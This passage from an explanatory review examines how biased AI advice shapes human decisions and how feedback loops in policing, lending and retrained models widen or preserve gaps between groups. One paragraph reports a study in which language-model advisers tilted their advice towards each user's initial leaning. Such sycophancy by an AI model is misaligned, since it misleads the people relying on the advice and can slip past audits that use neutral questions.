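| | 30% risk | 60% risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 28% | 70% | 42 points |
| With the score | 22% | 79% | 57 points |

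The gap between the two defendants has grown by 15 points, even though nobody's opinion of how risky they are has changed. Participants rated Black defendants as riskier on average than white defendants, so a sharper response to risk would tend to widen the racial gap too.

According to Green and Chen, the racial gap in detention rates grew from 8.8 percentage points to 10.4, even though detention fell for both groups. The average rates they give for each race imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 points to 9.6. They also ran simulations to isolate the effect of people giving risk more weight. The gap was 5.6 points when the score changed only people's estimates of risk, and 7.5 when it also changed how much weight they gave those estimates. That difference is only about one standard deviation of the simulated results. The evidence that people gave risk more weight is therefore much stronger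 than the evidence about how much this widened the racial gap.

In the loan task, which had no data on race, people also changed how they weighed risk. The score lowered their average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more approvals. But the rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it) because people became less willing to accept any given level of risk. They were not given a recommendation and had no reason to fear blame for going against one, unlike the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

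### After the advice stops

Glickman and Sharot left open how long an acquired bias lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had already found that people who worked with a biased system on a simulated medical task repeated its errors after the help ended. The two psychologists' later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), tests whether a warning reduces the effect.

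Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, according to whether dark or light cells were more common. In the third experiment, with 243 people, two groups received advice from a simulated AI system for the first 60 images. The advice was wrong on every sample with 60% dark cells and correct on all others. Before starting, one of these groups read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. A third group worked without advice throughout. The researchers then told everyone that the system was off and asked them to classify another 25 images.

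| Errors on samples with 60% dark cells | First phase | After the system was off |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Advice and a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No advice | 4% | 6% |

People who had received advice without a warning still made four times as many errors as people who had never had advice. They could do the task easily, and more than 80% of them noticed that the system made mistakes. On average, they estimated its error rate at 19.3%, close to the true 16.7%. They apparently knew the system was unreliable but kept some of its bias.

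The evidence that the warning helps is mixed. In the second experiment, with 198 people, participants who read it made significantly fewer errors overall. In the third, it made little difference while the system was on. Vicente and Matute say it reduced the bias afterwards, because the unwarned group's error rate (24%) was significantly higher than that of people who got no advice (6%), while the warned group's (15%) was not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't significant either, so this experiment doesn't establish that the warning helped.

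The whole session took about 13 minutes, so "after" means a few minutes later. The errors had already become less common by then and might have disappeared by the next day. But participants had seen only ten wrong recommendations, and a recruiter could see thousands. Neither experiment involved bias against a group of people. Participants might resist that kind of bias more than a mistake about cells, or might find it harder to notice.

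### When the adviser is a language model

In most of these experiments, the adviser gave a label or a score. Someone who consults a chatbot can also ask questions and argue, but this doesn't always make the advice more effective. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed their donations. The decision may have been hard to influence.

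A chatbot's bias can also depend on the person it is advising. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked through a selection of 30 decision problems, saying which way they leaned before consulting a language model. In all 30, the model's advice disproportionately favoured the person's initial leaning. If this happened in hiring, a recruiter who leaned towards group A and one who leaned towards group B would get opposite advice about the same applicants. An auditor who tested the model with neutral questions could miss this.

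When a language model gives equally good advice about two groups, it may leave the gap between them unchanged. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about treatment. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The doctors then got advice from GPT-4, an older language model, and could revise their answers. GPT-4's suggestions didn't depend on the patient's race or gender.

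Doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The gap, which favoured the Black woman, went from 16 points to 15. With only 25 doctors in each group and a single medical case, the trial could have missed a moderate change in the gap. It shows that professionals will take good advice from a language model, so they would probably sometimes take bad advice too.

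### Would the same thing happen at work?

Green and Chen argue that professionals often have the same biases as everyone else. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. This suggests that legal training doesn't stop a score from widening the gap in how judges treat the two, although the experiment can't show whether the judges changed their estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

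Judges, recruiters and social workers also have information that experimenters leave out. In Allegheny County, hotline staff could check a family's records and often recognised when a faulty score was too low. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had little reason to disagree with the system, because the people it recommended were as qualified as those it passed over.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026), who works for the Danish company Jobindex, compared lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform. Some came from recruiters searching a database of CVs, some from an automated matching system, and some from a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the lists from the automated system alone, and more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer results. This suggests that people can correct a model's bias when they have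 time to think. But recruiters who deliberate more may differ from others in many ways, so this association doesn't prove that giving everyone more time would help.

Accountability could make professionals more careful or more obedient. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. If a company praised its staff for following the model, they might follow it more than the experiment suggests.

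Experimenters often plant cruder biases than those found in real systems. A hiring tool that rejected every Black applicant would probably attract attention quickly, so the 90% result is little evidence of what happens in ordinary use. The moderate condition is more realistic because its bias was taken from real language models, and perhaps more worrying because participants reproduced that bias almost exactly.

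The starting point in Wilson and colleagues' study may be less realistic. Without advice, their participants treated racial groups about equally, so any biased system was bound to look worse than people alone. The real employers in Bohren and colleagues' study had a racial gap of 13 percentage points in callbacks for inexperienced applicants. If recruiters at such an employer exactly copied a model with a 5-point gap, their decisions would still be biased, but less than before.

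## How do a system's decisions feed back into its data and widen a gap?

In most of the experiments on biased advice, the model stayed the same while people adapted to it. But employers, banks and police forces often train next year's model on decisions that this year's model influenced, because those data are the easiest to collect. The gap between groups can then change with each round of training, even if the software's design and its users stay the same.

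### Five things a decision can change

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted feedback loops into five kinds, based on which part of the pipeline a decision changes, and checked them against 27 papers. A single lender's decisions could create all five kinds.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it feeds |
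|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pipeline | People from a group that the bank often refuses stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | The people themselves | A refused shop owner can't buy stock and becomes less able to repay | Historical |
| Feature | Their recorded characteristics | A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score, and a refused applicant has no chance to | Measurement |
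| Outcome | The result that the bank records | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Measurement |
| Model | The training set | The bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to | Representation |

Representation bias means that the data include too few people from some of the groups the system will judge. Measurement bias means that a recorded feature or outcome captures what it is meant to measure less accurately for one group than for another. Historical bias can exist even in perfectly accurate data, because earlier unfairness shaped the world the data describe.

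Better measurement will help refused applicants whose credit scores are misleadingly low. But if refusals have made applicants poorer, their low scores are correct, and an auditor who compares the records with reality will find no errors.

Some feedback loops arise when people try to get a better decision. A student who learns that a college relies on a test might study harder and become better prepared, which is an individual loop. Or the student might learn tricks that raise only the score, which is a feature loop. Pagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often don't clearly distinguish the two.

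### Patrols and recorded crime

The best-known mathematical account of a model loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) describe the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, while crime in the other district goes unrecorded.

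Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and each district starts with one record. The records change only on days when the officer finds a crime. Here is one possible run.

| Latest discovery | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| In A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| In A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| In B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
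| In A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| In A | 5 | 2 | 71% |

District A now gets 71% of the patrols because of chance results on a few days. Collecting more data does not pull the share back towards 50%. The next discovery has a 5 in 7 chance of being in A, which would raise A's share to 75%, and a 2 in 7 chance of being in B, which would lower it to 62.5%. The average of these, weighted by probability, is still 71%.

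Each new record also counts for less than the one before. The first discovery moved A's share by 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 100 balls, one more moves it by less than a point. The share therefore settles, and it can settle at any value. When each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of these two identical districts ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

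A longer history reduces the effect of chance. With 50 records in each district at the start, A's final share will usually be between 40% and 60%. But a long history also preserves old bias. If past policing left 600 records in A and 400 in B, A will keep getting about 60% of the patrols, even though crime is equal in the two districts. On average, the loop preserves the gap in those starting records but doesn't widen it.

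Amplification begins when the districts really differ, even slightly. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the patrols will eventually approach 100%. Each patrol in B produces 10% more records on average than one in A, so B gets more patrols, which produce still more records. If the police allocated patrols using only the latest round of records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's would grow by 10% a round.

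| Round | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 99% |

A split that matched the crime rates would keep B's share at 52%. The loop passes 52% after one round because every round counts the difference in crime again.

The proof establishes where the process ends but not how long it takes. If each round lasted six months, B would need ten years to reach 87%. A system that discards old data can drift much faster than one that keeps everything, because old records dilute the effect of new ones. If the police kept every record, as in the simplest version of the urn, and started with 100 in each district, B's share of patrols would reach two-thirds only after nearly three million patrols.

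Ensign and colleagues simulated a version that discards older records, using data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most police records had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimates based on public health surveys put their true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols that matched those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the district with more crime, but the simulated patrols ended up spending all their time there.

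Real police forces also record crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where patrols go. If reports and discoveries get equal weight in the Oakland example, the urn's formula gives the busier district a share of about 60%. Ensign and colleagues stress that this is still wrong, but the error is 3 points instead of 43. The improvement depends on their assumption that residents of every district report crime at its true rate. If people in one district are less willing to call the police, the reports are biased too.

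### Weighting what the police see

Adjusting crime counts for how likely the police were to see each crime can break the loop. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime and 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A. At a 10% discovery rate, they will find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 100 for A (90 ÷ 0.9) and 100 for B (10 ÷ 0.1), so the next patrols split evenly. If the rate in B were 11%, the adjusted counts would be 100 and 110, which is the true ratio.

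Survey statisticians have long used this kind of weighting when some people were more likely to be sampled than others. Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records. They keep each record from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. In the example with equal crime, this would leave about nine records from each district. An organisation can do this without access to the software's code, because only the input changes. When Ensign and colleagues ran year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions varied widely from run to run. With the filter, the predictions stayed close to the true ratio, though they were still noisy.

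The method's estimate for B will be imprecise because it depends on only ten discoveries. If the police stop going to B altogether, no weight can help, because there are no records to multiply.

### Applicants who never get the chance to repay

A lender faces a more severe version of the same problem, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends only to groups whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%. Groups A and B both have a true rate of 85%. The bank has made 200 loans to group A but only 20 to group B, and by chance five of those 20 borrowers defaulted. The bank therefore estimates B's repayment rate at 75% and stops lending to the group. Ten years later, the bank has thousands of new records but none from group B, so its estimate for B is still 75%.

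The opposite mistake would correct itself. If a group's true repayment rate were 75% and the bank thought it was 85%, the bank would keep lending, see the defaults and lower its estimate. Over time, then, the bank corrects only the estimates that were too generous. This hurts small groups more, even when the bank applies the same rule to everyone. A group that repays 85% of its loans has about a 17% chance of falling below the bank's standard in a sample of 20, but only about a 2% chance in a sample of 200.

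Real lenders use many characteristics instead of one average per group, but the same thing can happen to any type of applicant the model scores too low, such as people with no credit history. A strict cut-off also prevents the accidental experiments that Cowgill describes, in which an inconsistent loan officer approves some of these applicants anyway.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that the resulting error can be as large as the model allows. In their example, every applicant would repay, and nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. One in ten has a trait that the model can either ignore or treat as a good sign. If the lender could see how everyone would behave, retraining would reduce the trait's weight to zero and all the applicants would get loans. But a lender that starts with even a little weight on the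 trait accepts only the people who have it. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, and the lender keeps refusing the other 90%.

Testing the model on past borrowers wouldn't reveal the mistake, since its predictions for them are excellent. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that such tests can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites research by Kallus and Zhou on the "residual unfairness" of policies that seem fair but were learned from data censored by an earlier policy.

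Lenders often try to make up for the missing data with "reject inference", estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the training data. In the experiments in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), this improved credit scoring, but the best models used estimated outcomes for only about 3% to 9% of the refused applicants. Adding more made the data look more like the whole population but hurt the model's performance, because many of the estimates were wrong.

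### Models that label their own training data

With reject inference, a model's predictions become training data. The same thing happens when a website's users accept automatic tags for their photographs, or when recruiters follow a model's recommendations and the company records the results as the recruiters' own decisions. The next model is then trained partly on the previous one's output. Taori and Hashimoto work out how much a bias can grow this way.

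Suppose that in each round people add $m$ new labels and the current model adds $k$. Let $\delta$ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. However many rounds follow, the difference between the model's bias and that of the original human labels will on average be no more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 100 human labels and 900 model labels per round, and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the limit is 0.10, so a model that exaggerates by 1 percentage point can end up at most 10 points away from the human labels.

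The error reaches its limit when human labels dilute it by as much as training adds. In the long run, nine-tenths of the training labels come from models and the rest come from people. If those models are off by 10 points, the human labels dilute the error to 9 points across the training data. Training then adds 1 point, so the next model is also off by 10. A smaller error grows toward 10 because dilution removes less than the point that training adds, while a larger error shrinks because dilution removes more.

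The invented hiring company would be in this position if its recruiters decided 200 of the 2,000 applications without seeing a score and followed the model for the rest. If they followed the model for all 2,000, $m$ would be zero and the formula would give no limit.

The guarantee requires what Taori and Hashimoto call uniform faithfulness. The training method must keep the model's bias within $\delta$ of the bias in its data for any set of labels, not just the original one. $\delta$ must not grow as the dataset gets larger. The people and cases given to the model, and the way humans label them, must also stay the same from round to round. Workplaces could easily break the labeling condition, since people who work with a biased model can pick up its bias and carry it into the labels that are supposed to dilute it.

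Sampling labels at random usually preserves the proportions in the data, but always picking the most likely label may not. In the nurse and doctor example, the second method can raise the share of "nurse" labels from 67% to 83% in a single round. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments show how much the choice of method matters.

In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs, and the model's labels reflected that balance closely from the start. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. The model had also become more accurate because it had more data, so not retraining it would have meant giving up that improvement.

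Another experiment used the photographs of activities in which Zhao and colleagues had found amplification. For activities that more often showed women, 70% of the people in the data were female, compared with 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds the figure had reached 97%, so most of the increase came from the first round of training and the loop added 7 points. With a $\delta$ of 20 points, the formula allows an error of 100 points, so it sets no effective limit here.

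In a third experiment, a small language model completed sentences, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model searched for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the calculated limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search method doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. When the model sampled words at random, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

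### Less reason to qualify

A decision rule can also change what people do. The data may then be entirely correct, unlike in the loops so far, where they misrepresent people who haven't changed. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how employers' beliefs about two identical groups can make the groups different.

In their model, workers decide whether to become qualified for a better job. Employers can't see who is qualified, but they have a test that returns "pass", "unclear" or "fail". Suppose a qualified worker has an even chance of "pass" or "unclear", while an unqualified worker gets "fail" 75% of the time and "unclear" 25% of the time. An employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one. The better job is worth 0.6 to every worker, and the cost of qualifying is spread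 evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups.

The outcome depends on how employers treat unclear results. Suppose they give group A the benefit of the doubt but not group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers who get promoted | 100% | 50% |
| Unqualified workers who get promoted | 25% | 0% |
| Increase in the chance of promotion from qualifying | 75 points | 50 points |
| Value of that increase to a worker | 0.45 | 0.30 |
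| Workers who choose to qualify | 45% | 30% |
| Unclear results that come from qualified workers | 62% | 46% |

The last row shows why the employers don't change course. An unclear result probably comes from a qualified worker in group A but from an unqualified one in group B, so employers profit from promoting workers with unclear results only in group A. The employers' own policies produce this difference between the groups, which then gives them a reason to keep those policies.

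In this example, employers are generous to a group if they think more than a third of its members are qualified. If they initially estimate that 35% of group A and 32% of group B are qualified, the true figures will move to 45% and 30%. The 3-point difference in their estimates leads to a 15-point difference in actual qualification rates and a 50-point gap in promotion rates among qualified workers.

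Better data wouldn't help, because even a model trained on a perfect record of who was qualified would correctly predict that members of group B are less likely to be qualified. One employer can't solve the problem alone either, because workers decide whether to become qualified before they know which employer they will meet.

Coate and Loury also consider a government rule requiring equal promotion rates. If group B is a small minority, employers comply mostly by promoting more of its members, including some who failed the test. In the example above, the rule raises B's qualified share from 30% towards 45%. But suppose the better job is worth 0.9 and a wrong promotion costs employers twice what a right one gains. Then 67.5% of group A and 45% of group B would qualify without the rule, but the rule would reduce B's share to 32.5%, because workers who expect to be promoted anyway have less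 reason to qualify. Employers would then have to keep a lower standard for group B indefinitely to meet the rule.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend this model to machine learning, where one rule often suits one group better than another. In their version, a person qualifies if

$$w\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) > C$$

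where $w$ is the value of being accepted, $C$ is the cost of qualifying, and TPR and FPR are the chances that the rule accepts a qualified and an unqualified member of the person's group. A rule that can't tell the two apart gives nobody a reason to make the effort. Both kinds of mistake have this effect, so a group can lose its incentive because the rule is too strict with it or because the rule is too lax.

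Microsoft's *When bias begets bias*, in which the lead author describes the research, gives the example of a university that admits students by test score. Qualified students in one group score above 1200, and those in another score above 1500. The university starts with a cut-off of 1400. Some qualified students from the lower-scoring group miss it, so fewer people in that group try to qualify. The applicants who score between 1200 and 1500 are now less promising on average, so the university raises the cut-off to 1500, which discourages the group further.

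The result depends on where the cut-off starts. Suppose, on a 100-point scale, qualified people score above 50 in group A and above 70 in group B. The groups are the same size, acceptance is worth 0.5, and costs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one.

| Cut-off | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Does the cut-off last? |
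|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| About 58 | 42% | 42% | No |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

The groups are equal at a cut-off of 58, but any small change upsets the balance. If the cut-off rises a little, fewer people in group A qualify, so the institution has less to lose by raising it again, and it ends at 70. If the cut-off falls a little, it ends at 50. Liu and colleagues find this pattern in both of the theoretical settings they study in detail, including one where neither group has a built-in disadvantage.

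If a shared rule identified qualified people perfectly in both groups, or separate rules did so for each group, the problem would disappear and both groups would qualify at the highest possible rate. Imperfect separate rules can keep the qualification rate low in a group that starts with few qualified members, because the best rule for that group alone may discourage its members more than a shared rule would.

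### When a loop dies out

Whether a gap grows depends largely on how much of it carries over from one round to the next. Suppose a model adds 1 percentage point to the gap each time it is retrained, and a fraction $\rho$ of the gap in one round's decisions passes into the next round's data.

| Fraction passed on ($\rho$) | Added gap after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
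| 0.5 | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 6.5 points | 9.9 points | 10 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 50 points | Grows to the maximum |
| 1.1 | 15.9 points | 100 points | At the maximum after 26 rounds |

When $\rho$ is below 1, the added gap levels off at $1/(1-\rho)$ points, and it would fade if the model stopped adding bias. Taori and Hashimoto's example, which has nine model labels for every human one, is the row for 0.9. The urn with equal crime has $\rho = 1$, so a gap that arises early by chance neither grows nor fades.

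A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, on which Valdrighi and colleagues build, gives a similar condition for systems whose decisions change the population. Repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

$\varepsilon$ measures how much the population shifts when the model changes, and $\beta$ measures how strongly a shift in the data affects the model. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the training objective penalises moving the model away from its best setting. If the ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model. The theorem assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcome, so a lender that sees only its own borrowers' outcomes can't rely on it.

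Few organisations could calculate these quantities, but they can check whether the system still receives evidence that could prove it wrong after it makes a mistake. Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of a website that recommends an item to 1,000 users from two groups. In one simulation, the site initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It kept receiving accurate new evidence about its users, and the error disappeared. In another, users who got no recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89, and the site could not learn about the users who had left.

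In a third simulation, the site learned only from users who received the recommendation. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for much longer for the other group. They eventually improved because random variation occasionally put someone from that group above the cut-off.

In some feedback loops, the gap between groups keeps reversing. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, the institution loses more from a wrong acceptance than it gains from a correct one, so it chooses the rule that best suits whichever group has fewer qualified members. More of that group's members then qualify, the other group falls behind, and the institution switches to the rule that suits the other group. An auditor who measured the gap in a single year could find either group ahead.

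A stable feedback loop can also maintain a wide gap. In the promotion example, the share of qualified workers stays at 45% in group A and 30% in group B, and qualified workers in group B remain half as likely to be promoted as those in group A. Each round reproduces the gap without widening it, even though the two groups began with the same abilities and costs.

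## Have feedback loops widened gaps in systems in use?

Feedback loops can widen a gap quickly in a mathematical model, but it is harder to tell whether they have done so in practice. None of the field studies below measured a gap between groups growing over several rounds of retraining. They provide evidence about parts of the loop, some of it much stronger than the rest.

Simulation is the weakest kind of evidence, since researchers run a model on real data but have to assume how its decisions change the next round's data. Observing a deployed system removes the need for that assumption, but other causes are hard to rule out. An experiment can isolate the cause, though most experiments end before a slow feedback loop would have much effect.

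### Simulated patrols in Oakland

In the best-known simulation, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran an algorithm published by PredPol, the company whose system Ensign and colleagues later simulated, on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. For every day of 2011, the algorithm forecast crime across a grid of the city and flagged the squares where it predicted the most crime for extra patrols.

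Lum and Isaac also used a national health survey to estimate where Oakland's drug users lived. Drug use seemed to be spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

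That twofold ratio came from bias already in the data, not from a feedback loop, because patrols had no effect on the records in this first simulation. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The forecasts for targeted squares rose further and further above those for other squares.

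This second result shows a feedback loop in predictions about places, but Lum and Isaac don't report whether it changed the racial ratio. If the algorithm was already flagging the same squares every day, raising their predicted risk would still send the same patrols to the same people.

Some critics objected that people may not use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum and Isaac worked, replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. This is correct, but the loop does depend on patrols finding more crime, and the 20% figure was an assumption.

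Arrest data from New York City suggest that drug records depend on where police focus their enforcement. *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's doctoral dissertation (2018), cites research on arrests for possessing marijuana in public. These rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their strategy and shifted enforcement from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. Police decisions can therefore transform the data, which is one link in the feedback loop. The example doesn't include the other link, in which a model retrained on the data influences patrols.

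PredPol's more basic objection is that it doesn't use drug offences or arrests to make its forecasts. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study didn't involve any predictions made for a police force. It adds that few outsiders had tested such software on real data because the companies hadn't publicly released any.

### When victims supply the data

Commercial systems mostly forecast crimes that victims report, such as burglary. This weakens the loop but doesn't make the data unbiased.

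In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) measured the possible error with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. About 10,000 residents had answered a survey on whether they were victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these figures, trained a PredPol-style model on the reported ones, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day, each one kilometre square.

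In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime, but only 13% of victims reported it. The model predicted about a fifth as many hot spots as the district actually had. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims went to the police, it predicted 26% too many hot spots. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. When the researchers adjusted the forecasts for each district's reporting rate, the predicted number of hot spots per district became more accurate, but the model still often chose the wrong squares.

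These errors are large, but they don't grow. Patrols never affected the data in this simulation, so it tests the effect of biased input, not of a feedback loop. Victims' reports could create a feedback loop only if policing changed how often people report crime.

Isaac's dissertation cites two studies suggesting that more policing can increase crime reporting. In Levitt's research on 26 American cities, a 10% increase in police officers per resident went with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. If the same were true of neighbourhoods, and police allocated patrols in proportion to reports, the feedback would soon level off. An initial 10% excess of patrols would produce 1.5% more reports and therefore 1.5% more patrols, then another 0.2%, until the excess reached about 11.8%. A system that sends patrols only to the few highest-ranked map squares could react more sharply,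 because a small change in reports can move a square onto the list.

The other study found the opposite change. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls. A model trained on those calls would assign fewer patrols to the same neighbourhoods, even if crime there had not fallen.

Patrols may also prevent crime, which would weaken the feedback loop by reducing reports in the places the model targets. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so the patrols added almost nothing to arrest records. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

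Simulations often leave this effect out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, lists this omission as a limitation, along with the use of one reporting rate for every neighbourhood. The researchers expect that longer runs could reverse the direction of the bias if the pattern of reported crime shifted.

### The Los Angeles trial

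The only experiment here that measured arrests by ethnicity comes from the Los Angeles police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial that ran in three of the force's divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, and the officers didn't know which had done so.

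The algorithm used the times and places of reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. These totals are the sums of the published counts for Black, Latino and white people, with North Hollywood's adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
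| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share | 48.5% | 55.8% |
| Latino share | 39.6% | 34.4% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled with the algorithm, but so did reported crime there, and arrests per reported crime did not rise.

The result for whole divisions is weaker than it looks. Only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a strong effect on patrols would barely have changed the total. The figures for the boxes are more relevant but much less precise. The Black share of arrests there was 7 points higher with the algorithm, and a rough 95% confidence interval, pooling the three divisions, runs from 2 points lower to 17 points higher. The researchers didn't find a bias, but they could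 have missed a fairly large one, so their conclusion that "predictive policing did not result in biased arrests" is too strong.

Isaac disputes the result more forcefully and makes two fair points. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and most of the arrests had little to do with the crimes the algorithm forecast. In the Foothill division, for example, only about 11% of arrests were for property crimes.

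Isaac's main statistical argument is flawed. He converted the arrests inside the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents of each group, ran the same test on the rates and got a significant result, but the test is valid only for counts. In a division with 10,000 Black residents, 2 arrests on analyst days and 9 on algorithm days would become rates of 20 and 90, and the test would treat 11 arrests as 110.

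Even a much larger trial of this design would have provided little evidence about feedback loops, because it compared the algorithm with analysts who may have shared its bias. For example, if the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps had both sent too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, raising the Black share of arrests from 40% to 50%, the trial would have shown no difference between them.

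Switching maps from day to day also risked spillover, as in the Dane County trial. Any extra crime reports from patrols on algorithm days entered the same police records that analysts could use for their own maps, so comparing the two kinds of map would miss much of the loop's effect. No division took part for longer than 239 days, but the loops critics worry about could take years.

Isaac also compared arrest rates before and after each division started using PredPol. The data run to early 2018, which is long enough for a loop to develop. In the parts of the Foothill division that already had the most reported crime, arrests per resident rose by nearly half for both Black and white people. In the equivalent parts of the Southwest division, they rose by 38% for Black residents and 45% for Latino residents, and fell for white residents. Isaac didn't compare these divisions with ones that never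 used PredPol, so anything else that changed policing in Los Angeles could explain the increases. He also didn't measure whether earlier patrols had changed later forecasts, so a loop here is an inference.

### A lender that once approved everyone

The evidence on lending is better in one respect, because a lender briefly removed the problem of selective labels. In *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues studied an Asian company that makes loans of about $450. They report that models trained on its staff's past lending inherited a bias in favour of women but generally reduced it. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2021).

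The company's staff decided 311,200 applications between January 2015 and September 2017 without a model, and approved about 44%. For one separate month, the company approved every applicant as an experiment. This showed which applicants would repay, even among those the staff would normally have refused.

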